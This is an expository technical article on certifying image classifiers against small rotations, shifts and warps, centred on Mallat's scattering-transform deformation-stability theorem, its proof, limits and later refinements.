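# Certified robustness of image classifiers to small geometric transformations

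## Image warps, trained classifiers and what a certificate states

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with many numerical parameters that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. A small rotation, shift or stretch of the picture should not change the class, but with trained classifiers it often does. Research on certified robustness to geometric transformations aims to prove that the class stays the same. Part of the demand comes from safety engineering, where Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, want such proofs for networks that detect runways while an aircraft lands.

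A classifier correctly labels a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels. If it still answers 7 when the picture is rotated by 5 degrees, that result covers only that angle. Further trials at 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees leave the angles between them untested. A proof that no rotation up to 5 degrees changes the label must cover the whole interval. One approach is to analyse the trained network, and another is to replace the network with its majority vote over random changes of the picture. A third is to start from a theorem, proved before any training, that limits how far a smooth distortion moves the features on which the classifier relies. The best-known theorem of this kind concerns the scattering transform, a fixed cascade of wavelet filters and absolute values.

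### The displacement field and its three sizes

The theorems treat a picture as a function f that gives a brightness to every point x of the plane. Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, describes a distortion by a displacement field τ, which attaches an arrow τ(x) to each point. The warp L_τ turns f into the picture

L_τ f(x) = f(x − τ(x)).

The new brightness at x is the old picture's brightness at the point reached by following the arrow backwards from x. In *ADef*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) instead write f(x + τ(x)), which reverses the arrows but keeps their lengths the same.

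Three numbers measure the field. The largest displacement, ‖τ‖∞, is the length of the longest arrow, in pixels. The largest gradient, ‖∇τ‖∞, measures how quickly the arrows change from point to point. ∇τ(x) is a matrix of first derivatives, and its size is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. The largest second derivative, ‖Hτ‖∞, measures how quickly the gradient changes per pixel.

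For a shift, every arrow is the same vector c, so the gradient is zero. For a rotation by an angle θ, let x be the position relative to the centre of the picture and let R₋θ be the rotation by −θ. The new picture has at x what the old one had at R₋θ x, so τ(x) = x − R₋θ x. This arrow is a chord of a circle of radius |x|, with length 2 sin(θ/2) |x|. The matrix I − R₋θ therefore stretches every vector by the same factor, and the gradient has size 2 sin(θ/2) everywhere. For 5 degrees that is 2 sin(2.5°) ≈ 0.087. A point 14 pixels from the centre, at the middle of one side of the 7, moves about 1.2 pixels, and a corner moves about 1.7.

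Mallat's example is the scaling τ(x) = sx, which turns f(x) into f((1 − s)x) and has a gradient of size |s|. With s = 0.087, the image grows by about a tenth, and all three sizes match those of the 5-degree rotation. A bound that depends on the warp only through these sizes is the same for both.

| Warp | Field τ(x) | Largest displacement | Largest gradient | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
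| Shift by c | c | length of c | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation by θ | x − R₋θ x | 2 sin(θ/2) · r | 2 sin(θ/2) | 0 |
| Scaling by s > 0 | sx | s · r | s | 0 |
| Ripple of height A and period P | (A sin(2πx₂/P), 0) | A | 2πA/P | 4π²A/P² |

Here r is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the picture. The ripple, which shifts rows of pixels left and right in a wave, is the only entry with a nonzero second derivative. With a height of 1 pixel and a period of 28 pixels, its gradient is 0.22 and its second derivative is 0.05. Shortening the period to 7 pixels raises these to 0.90 and 0.81, although the longest displacement arrow is still one pixel long.

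Displacement alone is therefore a poor measure of how distorted a picture looks. In *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) make the same point with fields that move each pixel independently by at most one grid step, which can leave the picture visibly pixelated. They limit both the displacement and what they call the flow, the largest difference in either coordinate between the displacements of neighbouring pixels. Flow is the pixel-grid counterpart of the gradient. A shift has flow 0, and the 5-degree rotation has flow sin 5° ≈ 0.087.

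### Why a guarantee against pixel noise does not cover a warp

Much of the literature on robustness concerns additive noise. The permitted changes are those that alter no pixel by more than a budget ε (the ℓ∞ norm), or those whose squared pixel changes add up to at most the square of a radius (the ℓ2 norm). Small warps tend to fall outside both sets. To first order,

f(x) − f(x − τ(x)) ≈ ∇f(x) · τ(x),

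so the change in brightness is roughly the displacement times the slope of the brightness, and at the edge of a pen stroke that slope is steep. Shift a sharp black-to-white edge by one pixel and a whole column of pixels goes from 0 to 1, the largest change a pixel can undergo.

Alaifari and colleagues searched for warps that mislead classifiers, then measured how far these warps moved pixels and how much they changed pixel values. On MNIST, the largest displacement averaged 1.1 to 1.2 pixels, about as far as the 5-degree rotation moves the middle of a side. The largest change in pixel value averaged about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual noise limits are 0.1 to 0.3. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, displacements of about 0.6 pixels changed pixel values by about 0.2, roughly 25 times the usual limit of 2/255.

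Certified ℓ2 radii are also too small to cover a one-pixel shift of a sharp edge. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. Shifting a full-height black-to-white edge by one pixel in a 224 × 224 colour image changes 224 pixels in three colour channels, an ℓ2 distance of √672 ≈ 26. If pixel values at the edge change in proportion to the shift, a shift of 0.12 pixels already reaches the radius of 3.0.

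Edges also change how fast pixel distance grows. Shifting an edge of length ℓ by t changes the pixels in a strip of area ℓt, and the ℓ2 distance is √(ℓt), so a shift four times smaller only halves the distance. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions* (2016) gives general bounds in which the exponent on the size of the warp is 1/2 for pictures with sharp edges and 1 for smooth ones. Pixel distance understates large warps, however. As Fawzi and Frossard (2015) point out in *Manitest*, the distance stops growing once a moved object no longer overlaps its old position, so a modest shift gives the same distance as a long shift combined with a large turn.

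Protection against pixel noise did not carry over to geometric transformations in tests by Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022). In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, they scaled, rotated and shifted every test image of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and found that every warped image differed from its original by more than the usual noise budgets allow. They also evaluated two networks trained against pixel noise, which kept 54% and 57% accuracy under a noise attack. Under the worst of a grid of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels, the same networks kept only 15.5% and 18.5%, while an ordinarily trained network kept 26%. Thirty degrees is large for a "small" transformation, and these figures come from attacks rather than certificates.

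### Scores, margins and certificates

A classifier usually has two parts. The representation Φ maps the image to a list of numbers called features. The head, which may be as simple as a weighted sum for each class, turns the features into one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. In a scattering classifier, the filters in Φ are fixed and training changes only the head, while in an ordinary neural network training changes both parts.

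The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the 7 scores 4.1 for "7", 2.6 for "1" and less for everything else, its margin is 1.5. A warp changes the label only if it closes that gap, so proving that the label stays the same requires a limit on how far the warp can move the scores.

The Lipschitz constant provides one such limit. A map F has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ holds for all pairs of inputs. The constant belongs to the scores, since labels jump at the boundary between two classes and, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note, no classifier that uses more than one label can satisfy such an inequality itself. A map with L at most 1 is nonexpansive. For a nonexpansive representation this gives

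‖Φ(f) − Φ(L_τ f)‖ ≤ ‖f − L_τ f‖,

which is true and of little use here, because the right-hand side is the pixel distance that small warps make large. Even the identity map, which returns the picture untouched, satisfies it. A deformation-stability bound puts a multiple of the size of τ on the right instead.

A certificate is a proof that the predicted class of a given image is the same for every warp in a stated set, the perturbation class. For the 7 and rotations up to 5 degrees, the proof must show that the score for "7" exceeds all the others at every angle θ from −5° to 5°. Many methods for finding such proofs are conservative and may fail to certify an image even when no warp in the set changes its label, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a weakness. Brau and colleagues use the word "certificate" for a radius within which the prediction cannot change. They also distinguish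 robustness from certifiability. A network may be robust with no way to prove it, and a linear classifier with small margins is easy to certify even though small perturbations can change its predictions.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure, is therefore the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. If a classifier labels 98 of 100 digits correctly and 80 have certificates, two of them for wrong labels, its certified accuracy is 78%.

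### Four kinds of statement about the same rotation

Results on this subject come in four kinds, which are easy to confuse because each can be described as showing that a classifier is "robust" to "rotations up to 5 degrees".

A bound on features holds for every picture and every displacement field that meet its assumptions, and its proof uses no training data or labels. Suppose the bound allows the features of a particular 7 to move by 0.3, and the trained head's decision boundary between "1" and "7" is 0.1 away from those features. The bound then doesn't establish whether a warp can change the predicted label of that picture.

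A certificate for one image, by contrast, applies only to that image and a particular trained classifier. It holds with mathematical certainty for the perturbations in its class, but any other image needs a separate certificate.

Randomised smoothing gives certificates that hold only with high probability. It builds a new, smoothed classifier, which returns the class the original network predicts most often when random noise changes the input. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. Nobody can compute the class probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them from samples. The certificate can be wrong because of this sampling, but if the estimates are sound, it covers every change in the stated set. If the permitted failure rate is 1 in 1,000 per image, a test of 10,000 images should produce at most about ten false certificates.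 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter therefore call their figures "approximate certified accuracy".

Accuracy measured on sampled warps proves nothing about warps outside the sample. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) test classifiers on random rotations and shifts, and also on the worst case from a grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which gives 775 versions of each image. Over a range of ±30 degrees, neighbouring angles in the grid are 2 degrees apart, and the angles between them are not tested. Fawzi and Frossard search for the smallest transformation that changes the label. Finding one shows that the classifier is not robust to transformations of that size, but the search can miss smaller ones, so it cannot certify robustness below that size.

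For a single classifier and perturbation class, the share of images classified correctly under every permitted warp is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy on any sample of those warps. If the certified accuracy were 78% and the worst-of-grid accuracy 91%, the true share would be between 78% and 91%, subject to sampling error if the certificate is statistical.

### Interpolation and image borders

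A digital picture has values only at pixel positions. *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (2017) models each value as a local average of a continuous signal, much as a camera sensor collects light over a small area. After a rotation, the point x − τ(x) usually lies between pixels, so an interpolation rule has to supply the brightness there. The common choice is bilinear interpolation. If the point lies a fraction u across and v down the square between four pixels, it weights those pixels by (1 − u)(1 − v), u(1 − v), (1 − u)v and uv. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021) also describes a rule that places a small Gaussian bump on every pixel.

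Interpolation loses information. If an image's columns alternate between 0 and 1, shifting it by half a pixel with bilinear interpolation averages neighbouring columns and produces a uniform grey of 0.5. A second half-pixel shift leaves the grey unchanged, whereas a single whole-pixel shift of the original would have swapped the columns. Rotations behave similarly. *TSS* (2020) gives the example that rotating an image twice by 15 degrees produces a different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees.

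Rotating a digitally rotated picture back does not restore the original, and this affects what a certificate covers in use. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) points out that when a classifier receives a picture that has already been rotated, a proof of stability around that picture does not show that the original had the same label. The problem does not arise with additive noise, because the original is as close to the noisy picture as the noisy picture is to the original. The paper therefore distinguishes an individual guarantee, which applies to the input received, from a distributional guarantee, which comes from certifying a test set in advance and describes what to expect on average.

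Sampling theory offers an exact alternative to bilinear interpolation, because a regular grid can represent a continuous signal whose frequencies stay below half the sampling rate (*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2021). However, the ideal interpolation formula needs an infinite grid. Real pictures end at a border, and a rotation brings in points from beyond it. Engstrom and colleagues fill the gap with black in one set-up and with a reflection of the picture in another. Ruoss and colleagues allow only displacement fields that never point outside the picture. Black fill is invisible on a digit with a black background, but on a photograph it adds dark wedges at the corners, which no displacement of the original content would produce.

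The theorems concern L_τ f, the continuous warp. Write g for the picture that the software actually produces, extended to a continuous function. For a nonexpansive Φ,

‖Φ(f) − Φ(g)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(f) − Φ(L_τ f)‖ + ‖L_τ f − g‖.

A deformation-stability bound limits the distance between Φ(f) and Φ(L_τ f). A guarantee for digital images must separately bound the distance between L_τ f and g, which depends on the image, the interpolation rule and the border fill.

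## The deformation-stability theorem for scattering features

The Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector ω, which points in the direction of oscillation and is longer for finer stripes, and a complex coefficient f̂(ω). Shifting the picture by c multiplies f̂(ω) by e^(−ic·ω), which has absolute value 1. The features Φ(f) = |f̂| therefore stay the same under every shift, which suits a classifier that should ignore position. However, slightly resizing the picture can change them greatly. Mallat designed the scattering transform to avoid this problem.

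Consider a patch of stripes f(x) = e^(iξ·x) w(x), where w is a smooth bump that fades the stripes out towards the edge of the patch. Its Fourier modulus is a bump centred at ξ. The scaling τ(x) = sx turns the patch into f((1 − s)x), whose bump lies at (1 − s)ξ. The bump has moved by |s||ξ|, while its width depends almost entirely on w. As long as the old and new bumps overlap, the distance between the two sets of features grows like

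|s| |ξ| ‖f‖.

A deformation-stability bound would need a single constant C such that this distance is at most C|s|‖f‖ for every image f. No such constant exists, because |ξ| can be arbitrarily large.

For a general warp, *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* (2026) gives the first-order rule that the frequency ξ near a point x becomes (I − ∇τ(x))ᵀξ, so a gradient of size ε shifts it by up to ε|ξ|. A scaling with s = 0.087 has a gradient of the same size as a 5-degree rotation. Stripes with a period of 4 pixels repeat 56 times across a patch 224 pixels wide, and this scaling reduces the count to about 51. The peak in the patch's Fourier transform has a width of only about one period per patch width, so the peaks before and after scaling no longer overlap. The features of the patch and its slightly enlarged copy are then about as far apart as those of two unrelated patterns. A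 5-degree rotation moves ξ equally far.

### Filters whose bands widen with frequency

A wavelet is a wave inside a short envelope, a ripple that rises and dies out within a few pixels. Mallat starts from a single wavelet ψ and obtains the others by squeezing and turning it:

ψ_λ(x) = 2^(dj) ψ(2^j r⁻¹x), with λ = 2^j r.

Here r is one of a finite set of rotations and d is the dimension, which is 2 for images. Halving a wavelet's width doubles both its frequency and the width of the frequency band it responds to.

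Wavelets avoid the Fourier modulus's instability because the width of the frequency band around a component at frequency ξ is proportional to |ξ|. A scaling by s moves the component by |s||ξ|, which is the same small fraction of its band at every scale. In Mallat's one-dimensional example, the basic wavelet has its centre at frequency 3π/2 and a band radius of roughly π. A scaling by 0.087 moves a component at the centre by 0.41, about 13% of the radius, and this percentage is the same for fine and coarse wavelets. Directional filters with thinner bands, such as curvelets, lack this property.

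### Building the features

Convolving the picture with a wavelet,

f ⋆ ψ_λ(x) = ∫ f(u) ψ_λ(x − u) du,

measures how strongly the picture oscillates around x at the scale and orientation λ. Mallat adds a local average A_J f = f ⋆ φ_J, where the smooth window φ_J(x) = 2^(−dJ) φ(2^(−J)x) is about 2^J pixels wide. The average captures the low frequencies, and wavelets at all finer scales capture the rest. Together they form the wavelet transform W_J f. Mallat chooses the filters so that their squared responses add up to 1 at every frequency, which gives ‖W_J f‖ = ‖f‖.

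Wavelet responses are still poor features for recognition because they move when the picture moves. Averaging f ⋆ ψ_λ over position gives zero, because a wavelet integrates to zero, and Mallat notes that every other translation-invariant linear feature of f ⋆ ψ_λ is zero too. A useful feature therefore needs a nonlinear step. One option is to align the phase of each response to cancel its oscillation, but averaging then gives the Fourier modulus, which is unstable. Phase alignment does not commute with scaling, and the operator norm of the commutator is 2 even for arbitrarily small scalings.

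The absolute value acts on each point separately, so it gives the same result before and after a warp. Applied to a wavelet response, it removes the rapid oscillation and leaves the envelope

U[λ]f = |f ⋆ ψ_λ|,

a slowly varying map of how much detail of type λ there is at each point. Averaging this map over the window gives a feature that small shifts barely change.

Averaging also discards information. Suppose two waves with frequencies ξ₁ and ξ₂ fall in the same wavelet band. Their envelope oscillates at the difference frequency |ξ₂ − ξ₁|, and a wide window averages the oscillation away. Mallat recovers it by convolving the envelope with a second set of wavelets and taking absolute values again. Repeating the step along a path p = (λ₁, …, λ_m) gives

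U[p]f = | … | |f ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ ψ_λ₂ | … ⋆ ψ_λm |,

S_J[p]f = U[p]f ⋆ φ_J.

The windowed scattering transform S_J f is the collection of S_J[p]f over all paths p, including the empty path, which gives the local average of the picture itself. The squared norm of S_J f is the sum of the squared norms of its members.

There are infinitely many paths, but few matter in practice. Each absolute value moves energy (squared norm) towards lower frequencies, so a path whose frequencies rise carries little of it. For a single bright point in one dimension and a cubic-spline wavelet, Mallat finds over 99.5% of the energy on paths whose frequencies fall. Keeping only such paths of length at most two, on a pixel grid with J = 3 and eight orientations, gives 1 + 24 + 192 = 217 feature maps, each averaged over about 8 pixels.

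### Why the transform is nonexpansive

The proof needs only the inequality | |a| − |b| | ≤ |a − b| for complex numbers and the fact that W_J is linear and preserves the norm. One layer of the transform, U_J, returns the local average A_J f and all the envelopes |f ⋆ ψ_λ|. For two pictures f and h, these facts give

‖U_J f − U_J h‖ ≤ ‖W_J f − W_J h‖ = ‖f − h‖.

Let e_n be the squared distance between the envelopes of f and h after n layers, so that e₀ = ‖f − h‖². Let o_n be the squared distance between their averaged outputs at that depth. Applying U_J to the envelopes of depth n produces the outputs of depth n and the envelopes of depth n + 1, so

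o_n + e_(n+1) ≤ e_n.

Adding these inequalities over all n gives o₀ + o₁ + … ≤ e₀, which is the claim ‖S_J f − S_J h‖ ≤ ‖f − h‖.

Setting h = 0 turns the inequalities into equalities, so the energy of the image equals the energy of the outputs so far plus the energy left in the envelopes. If the remainder tends to zero with depth, S_J preserves the norm, ‖S_J f‖ = ‖f‖. Mallat proves this decay for wavelets that satisfy an "admissibility" condition, which he checks numerically for a cubic-spline wavelet in one dimension. Chua, Hirn and Little (2022), in *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform*, object that very few wavelets meet the condition and that they know of no example above one dimension. They mention a later proof under milder assumptions, but also only in one dimension. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* credits Waldspurger with a proof of norm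 preservation under substantially weaker assumptions and does not mention a restriction to one dimension.

Mallat states the stability theorem for admissible wavelets as well, but the proof uses only a norm-preserving wavelet transform and smooth, decaying filters. The shortage of admissible wavelets for images therefore does not affect the upper bound.

### The theorem

Let ‖Δτ‖∞ be the largest difference between any two arrows of the displacement field, and let U_n f be the collection of all envelopes along paths of length n, with U₀ f = f. The journal version of the paper, which Mallat published in 2012, gives the result as Theorem 2.12. There is a constant C such that, for every twice continuously differentiable field τ with ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2 and every picture f for which the sum below is finite,

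‖S_J L_τ f − S_J f‖ ≤ C (‖U₀ f‖ + ‖U₁ f‖ + ‖U₂ f‖ + …) K(τ),

where

K(τ) = 2^(−J) ‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞ max(log(‖Δτ‖∞/‖∇τ‖∞), 1) + ‖Hτ‖∞.

If the features come only from paths shorter than m, the bound becomes

C m ‖f‖ K(τ),

because no layer has a larger norm than the picture. Mallat applies this version with m = 4, since in audio and image applications paths longer than 3 carry negligible energy.

The finite-depth bound depends on the image only through its norm, not its slope, so sharp edges do not increase it. For example, shifting one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel swaps the two colors, and the pixel distance between the original and shifted images is √2 times the norm of the original. With an 8-pixel window, the bound on the distance between their scattering features is C m ‖f‖/8. According to *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering*, this is still the only known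 theorem on warps of the plane that covers a scattering transform of full depth and derives stability from the filters instead of assuming a smooth image.

The displacement term, 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞, is the ratio of the largest displacement to the width of the window. For a pure shift it is the only nonzero term, and it shrinks as the window grows. The gradient term measures stretching and rotation, and widening the window does not reduce it. Its logarithmic factor is large when the gradient stays steady over a long distance, so that displacements at distant points differ greatly. The second-derivative term, ‖Hτ‖∞, is large when the gradient changes quickly.

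The ripple from the previous section, 1 pixel high with a period of 28 pixels, shows the relative sizes of the three terms. With an 8-pixel window, the displacement term is 0.125. The gradient is 0.22 and the displacements at any two points differ by at most 2 pixels, so the gradient term is 0.22 × log 8.9 ≈ 0.49, using natural logarithms. The second-derivative term adds 0.05, for a total of K ≈ 0.67.

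That total depends on the unit of length, since ‖Hτ‖∞ is a rate per pixel and the logarithm contains a length in pixels. Mallat's formula for the features of a rescaled picture implies that the theorem holds with the same C if one measures every length in units of 2, 4 or 8 pixels. In units of 4 pixels, the ripple's logarithm drops below 1, its second-derivative term rises to 0.20, and K falls to about 0.55. For a given field, one can therefore compute K in whichever of these units makes it smallest.

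The condition ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2 keeps the warp well short of folding the image over itself. Mallat allows gradients up to 1 if C is multiplied by (1 − ‖∇τ‖∞)^(−d). For the ripple with a period of 7 pixels, the gradient is 0.90 and this factor is about 95.

### How the proof works

The features are local averages of envelopes, and the proof treats the averaging and the envelopes separately. Adding and subtracting the warped features L_τ S_J f gives

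S_J L_τ f − S_J f = (L_τ S_J f − S_J f) + (S_J L_τ f − L_τ S_J f).

The averaging error L_τ S_J f − S_J f is the change in the feature maps when one warps them directly. The commutator S_J L_τ f − L_τ S_J f is the difference between the features of the warped image and the warped features of the original image.

The averaging error is small because the maps are blurred. Evaluating a blurred map at x − τ(x) instead of x replaces the weight φ_J(x − u) by φ_J(x − τ(x) − u). The slope of the window, integrated over the plane, is proportional to 2^(−J), so the total change in the weights is at most 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞ times a constant. Mallat turns this into a bound on the operator with Schur's lemma, which requires control of the weights when one integrates over x as well as over u. Integrating over x costs a further factor of at most 2^d, because the warp can compress areas. The result is

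‖L_τ A_J − A_J‖ ≤ 2^(d−J) ‖∇φ‖₁ ‖τ‖∞,

where ‖∇φ‖₁ is the integral of the slope of φ.

For the commutator, consider a single layer. The absolute value commutes exactly with the warp, so any discrepancy comes from the wavelet transform. Let κ be the norm of the commutator of W_J with L_τ. Feeding a warped picture into the layer then gives the same result as warping the layer's output, up to an error of at most κ‖f‖. The later layers cannot enlarge this error, because they are nonexpansive. The warp now acts on the envelopes U₁ f, and moving it through the next layer costs at most κ‖U₁ f‖. After all the layers, the total is

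κ (‖U₀ f‖ + ‖U₁ f‖ + ‖U₂ f‖ + …).

This step produces the sum of norms in the theorem, and it is also why the finite-depth bound grows with m.

The remaining step, bounding κ, is the hardest part of the proof. At each scale, Mallat compares a wavelet filter with its warped version. The comparison depends on the displacements at two points only through their difference τ(x) − τ(u), so any common shift cancels. He then sorts the scales into three ranges.

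When the wavelet is wider than the length ‖Δτ‖∞/‖∇τ‖∞, the difference between two arrows is small compared with the wavelet's width. The errors halve with each doubling of that width, so their sum stays proportional to ‖∇τ‖∞. Between that length and the unit of length, each doubling adds an error of at most a constant times ‖∇τ‖∞. The number of these doublings is the logarithm in K(τ). Since the transform has no wavelets coarser than its window, this number is at most about J, and Mallat notes that max(J, 1) can replace the logarithm.

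There are infinitely many fine scales, spaced by factors of two. The error at each is at most a constant times ‖∇τ‖∞, so adding these bounds one by one would give infinity. Mallat first replaces τ(x) − τ(u) by its linear approximation ∇τ(u)(x − u). The remainder contributes at most a constant times 2^(−j)‖Hτ‖∞ at scale j, and these bounds have a finite sum. For the linear part he uses Cotlar's lemma, which bounds sums of nearly orthogonal operators. The errors from widely separated scales lie in nearly separate frequency bands, so they add up much like perpendicular vectors. This argument needs the wavelet to integrate to zero.

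The published proof needs a stronger decay assumption than the one it states. Mallat assumes that φ, ψ and their first and second derivatives decay at least as fast as (1 + |x|)^(−d−2). To estimate the Taylor remainder, he multiplies this rate by |x|² and integrates over the whole space, but that integral diverges logarithmically, so the step fails. Decay at the rate (1 + |x|)^(−d−3) makes the integral finite without changing the form of the bound, and a wavelet with a Gaussian envelope decays much faster than that.

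### What the theorem leaves open

A certificate requires a numerical value for C, which the theorem doesn't give. The averaging error has an explicit constant, 4‖∇φ‖₁ for images. But in the estimate of the wavelet commutator, Mallat uses C for a generic constant that changes from line to line. It depends on the filters, and he doesn't compute it for any of them. The distance between the features of f and L_τ f is at most ‖f‖ + ‖L_τ f‖ regardless of the theorem, so the bound is informative only when C m K(τ) is below about 2.

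The full-depth version also requires the sum ‖U₀ f‖ + ‖U₁ f‖ + … to be finite. Mallat proves only that the sum of the squares is finite, for pictures with a weak form of regularity and an admissible wavelet. This is a weaker property, since norms that fell like 1/n would have a finite sum of squares but an infinite sum. His numerical experiments suggest exponential decay for a large class of functions, but he does not determine which ones. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* reports a more recent result that the energy of general square-integrable inputs can decay arbitrarily slowly with depth. The full-depth bound is therefore not available for every picture. A classifier that uses a fixed number of layers avoids the problem, because the factor m‖f‖ is always finite.

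Corollary 2.15 gives a cleaner bound for pictures that vanish outside a fixed bounded region. If

2^J ≥ ‖τ‖∞/‖∇τ‖∞,

the displacement term and the logarithm disappear, and the distance between the features is at most

C (‖U₀ f‖ + ‖U₁ f‖ + …) (‖∇τ‖∞ + ‖Hτ‖∞),

with a constant C that depends on the region. This is the form closest to what one would want from a stability theorem, since it contains only the distortion and not the distance travelled. As before, m‖f‖ can replace the sum of norms for paths shorter than m.

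The required window width depends on the warp. The 28-pixel ripple needs 2^J ≥ 4.5 pixels, so an 8-pixel window is enough. For a rotation about the centre, the ratio is r, the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the picture, so a rotation by 0.1 degrees needs the same window as one by 5 degrees. For a 28-pixel digit, r is about 20 pixels and the next power of two is 32, so the window must be wider than the picture. With a smaller window, Theorem 2.12 still applies, but its displacement term remains. Rotating the entire plane would produce unlimited displacements, so both results require a field that matches the rotation on the picture and levels off smoothly outside it. A shift has zero gradient, so no finite window satisfies the condition.

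Mallat proves that widening the window by increasing J by 1 never increases the distance between the features of any two pictures. This holds for a 7 and a 1 as well as for a digit and its warped copy. A wider window therefore tightens the stability bound but may also bring the classes closer together, which the theorem does not account for.

Subtracting the predictable part of the displacement error is another way to reduce it. Theorem 2.16 shows that subtracting the first-order effect of moving the feature maps by τ reduces the displacement term to 2^(−2J)‖τ‖∞² and leaves the gradient and second-derivative terms unchanged. For a displacement of 1 pixel and a window of 8 pixels, the term falls from 1/8 to 1/64. Mallat proposes using the approximation to estimate the displacement field between two pictures, such as successive video frames. The correction applies only to the difference between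 the feature maps, so the raw features a classifier receives still change by the full amount.

### How far the features must move

No better proof could remove the gradient term altogether. For the scaling τ(x) = sx in the plane, with s between 0 and 1, the warped picture f((1 − s)x) is an enlarged copy and has norm ‖f‖/(1 − s). If the wavelet is admissible, the complete scattering transform preserves both norms, and the triangle inequality gives

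‖S_J L_τ f − S_J f‖ ≥ ‖L_τ f‖ − ‖f‖ = (s/(1 − s)) ‖f‖ > s‖f‖.

Mallat states the slightly weaker bound s‖f‖/2. For s = 0.087, the features must move by at least 9.5% of the picture's norm. The lower and upper bounds together show that the distance is of order s. However, the lower bound includes paths of every length, while the upper bound C m s‖f‖ includes only short ones, so the two are comparable only where long paths carry little energy.

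The argument relies only on a change in total energy, so it does not cover rotations, which leave the norm unchanged. Enlarging a white digit on a black background increases the digit's area and therefore the image's norm, but a classifier that rescales every feature vector to length 1 would remove this difference.

Scattering features still change when the picture rotates, because each path includes filter orientations. Mallat shows that rotating the picture by an angle in the filter set rotates the feature maps and turns every orientation in their paths by the same angle. With eight orientations 22.5 degrees apart, a turn of 22.5 degrees moves the response of each pen stroke into the neighbouring orientation channel. A wider window cannot undo this, because it averages over position, not orientation. For tasks where orientation should not matter, Mallat constructs a separate version that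 applies a further scattering transform over the rotation angle.

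## What the bounds require of the warp, the filters and the image

Mallat's theorem requires a displacement field with two bounded derivatives and a transform built from wavelets, but its finite-depth version holds for every image of finite norm. Later papers relax or replace these conditions one at a time. A bound of Mallat's type can fail if the warp is too rough or the filters' frequency bands are too thin. If the image is smooth, a bound holds for every nonexpansive representation, whatever its filters.

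### How rough the warp can be

The second-derivative term in Mallat's bound, ‖Hτ‖∞, excludes some gentle warps. Suppose a warp leaves everything to the left of a vertical line in place and moves a point at a small distance u to the right of the line by a·u^(3/2), where a is a small number. The gradient there is 1.5a·u^(1/2), which starts at zero and grows continuously. But the second derivative grows without bound as u approaches zero, so K(τ) is infinite.

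Nicola and Trapasso (2022), in *Stability of the Scattering Transform for Deformations with Minimal Regularity*, proved that the wavelet scattering transform is stable under such warps as well. They measure the continuity of the gradient with a Hölder exponent α between 0 and 1. Let |∇τ|_α be the largest value of

|∇τ(x) − ∇τ(y)| / |x − y|^α

over all pairs of points. The bounded fields with a bounded gradient and a finite |∇τ|_α form the class C^(1+α). For these fields, still with ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2, Mallat's bound remains true when |∇τ|_α replaces ‖Hτ‖∞ in K(τ). In the example, α is 1/2 and the new term is 1.5a near the line.

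The constant C now depends on α. In Mallat's proof, the error of the linear approximation halves from one fine scale to the next. With a Hölder gradient, the error at scale j decreases only as 2^(−αj), and the sum over the fine scales is proportional to 1/(1 − 2^(−α)). This factor is 2 for α = 1 and about 15 for α = 0.1. At α = 0, the errors stop shrinking and the proof no longer works.

With less than one derivative, stability itself can fail. Nicola and Trapasso show this with a one-dimensional signal f that equals x between 0 and 2π, a ramp of steadily increasing brightness, and falls smoothly to zero outside. Their displacement field is

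τ(x) = −(A/N) sin(Nx) b(x),

where b is a smooth bump on the same interval and A is small enough to keep the gradient below 1/2 for every N. On a ramp of slope 1, a displacement changes the brightness by exactly its own length, so f(x − τ(x)) − f(x) = −τ(x). The warp therefore adds a faint ripple of frequency N to the ramp, with a norm proportional to 1/N.

The ramp's energy lies at low frequencies and the ripple's lies near N. If N is large, their energies barely overlap in any wavelet band, so the features of the warped signal are close to the sum of the ramp's features and the ripple's features. The proof assumes a wavelet whose Fourier transform is zero outside a bounded interval of positive frequencies, and the scattering transform preserves the norm for such a wavelet. The features therefore move by at least a fixed amount of order 1/N.

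The last step squeezes the signal and the field together:

f_n(x) = 2^(n/2) f(2^n x), τ_n(x) = 2^(−n) τ(2^n x).

After n steps, squeezing has divided the displacement by 2^n but left the norm of the signal and the gradient of the field unchanged. Because scattering features follow a change of scale, they still change by at least the same fixed amount for every n and every window width. For any α below 1, the Hölder norm of τ_n shrinks at least as fast as 2^(−n(1−α)), so no constant C makes C‖τ‖‖f‖ an upper bound on the change in the features when ‖τ‖ is this norm.

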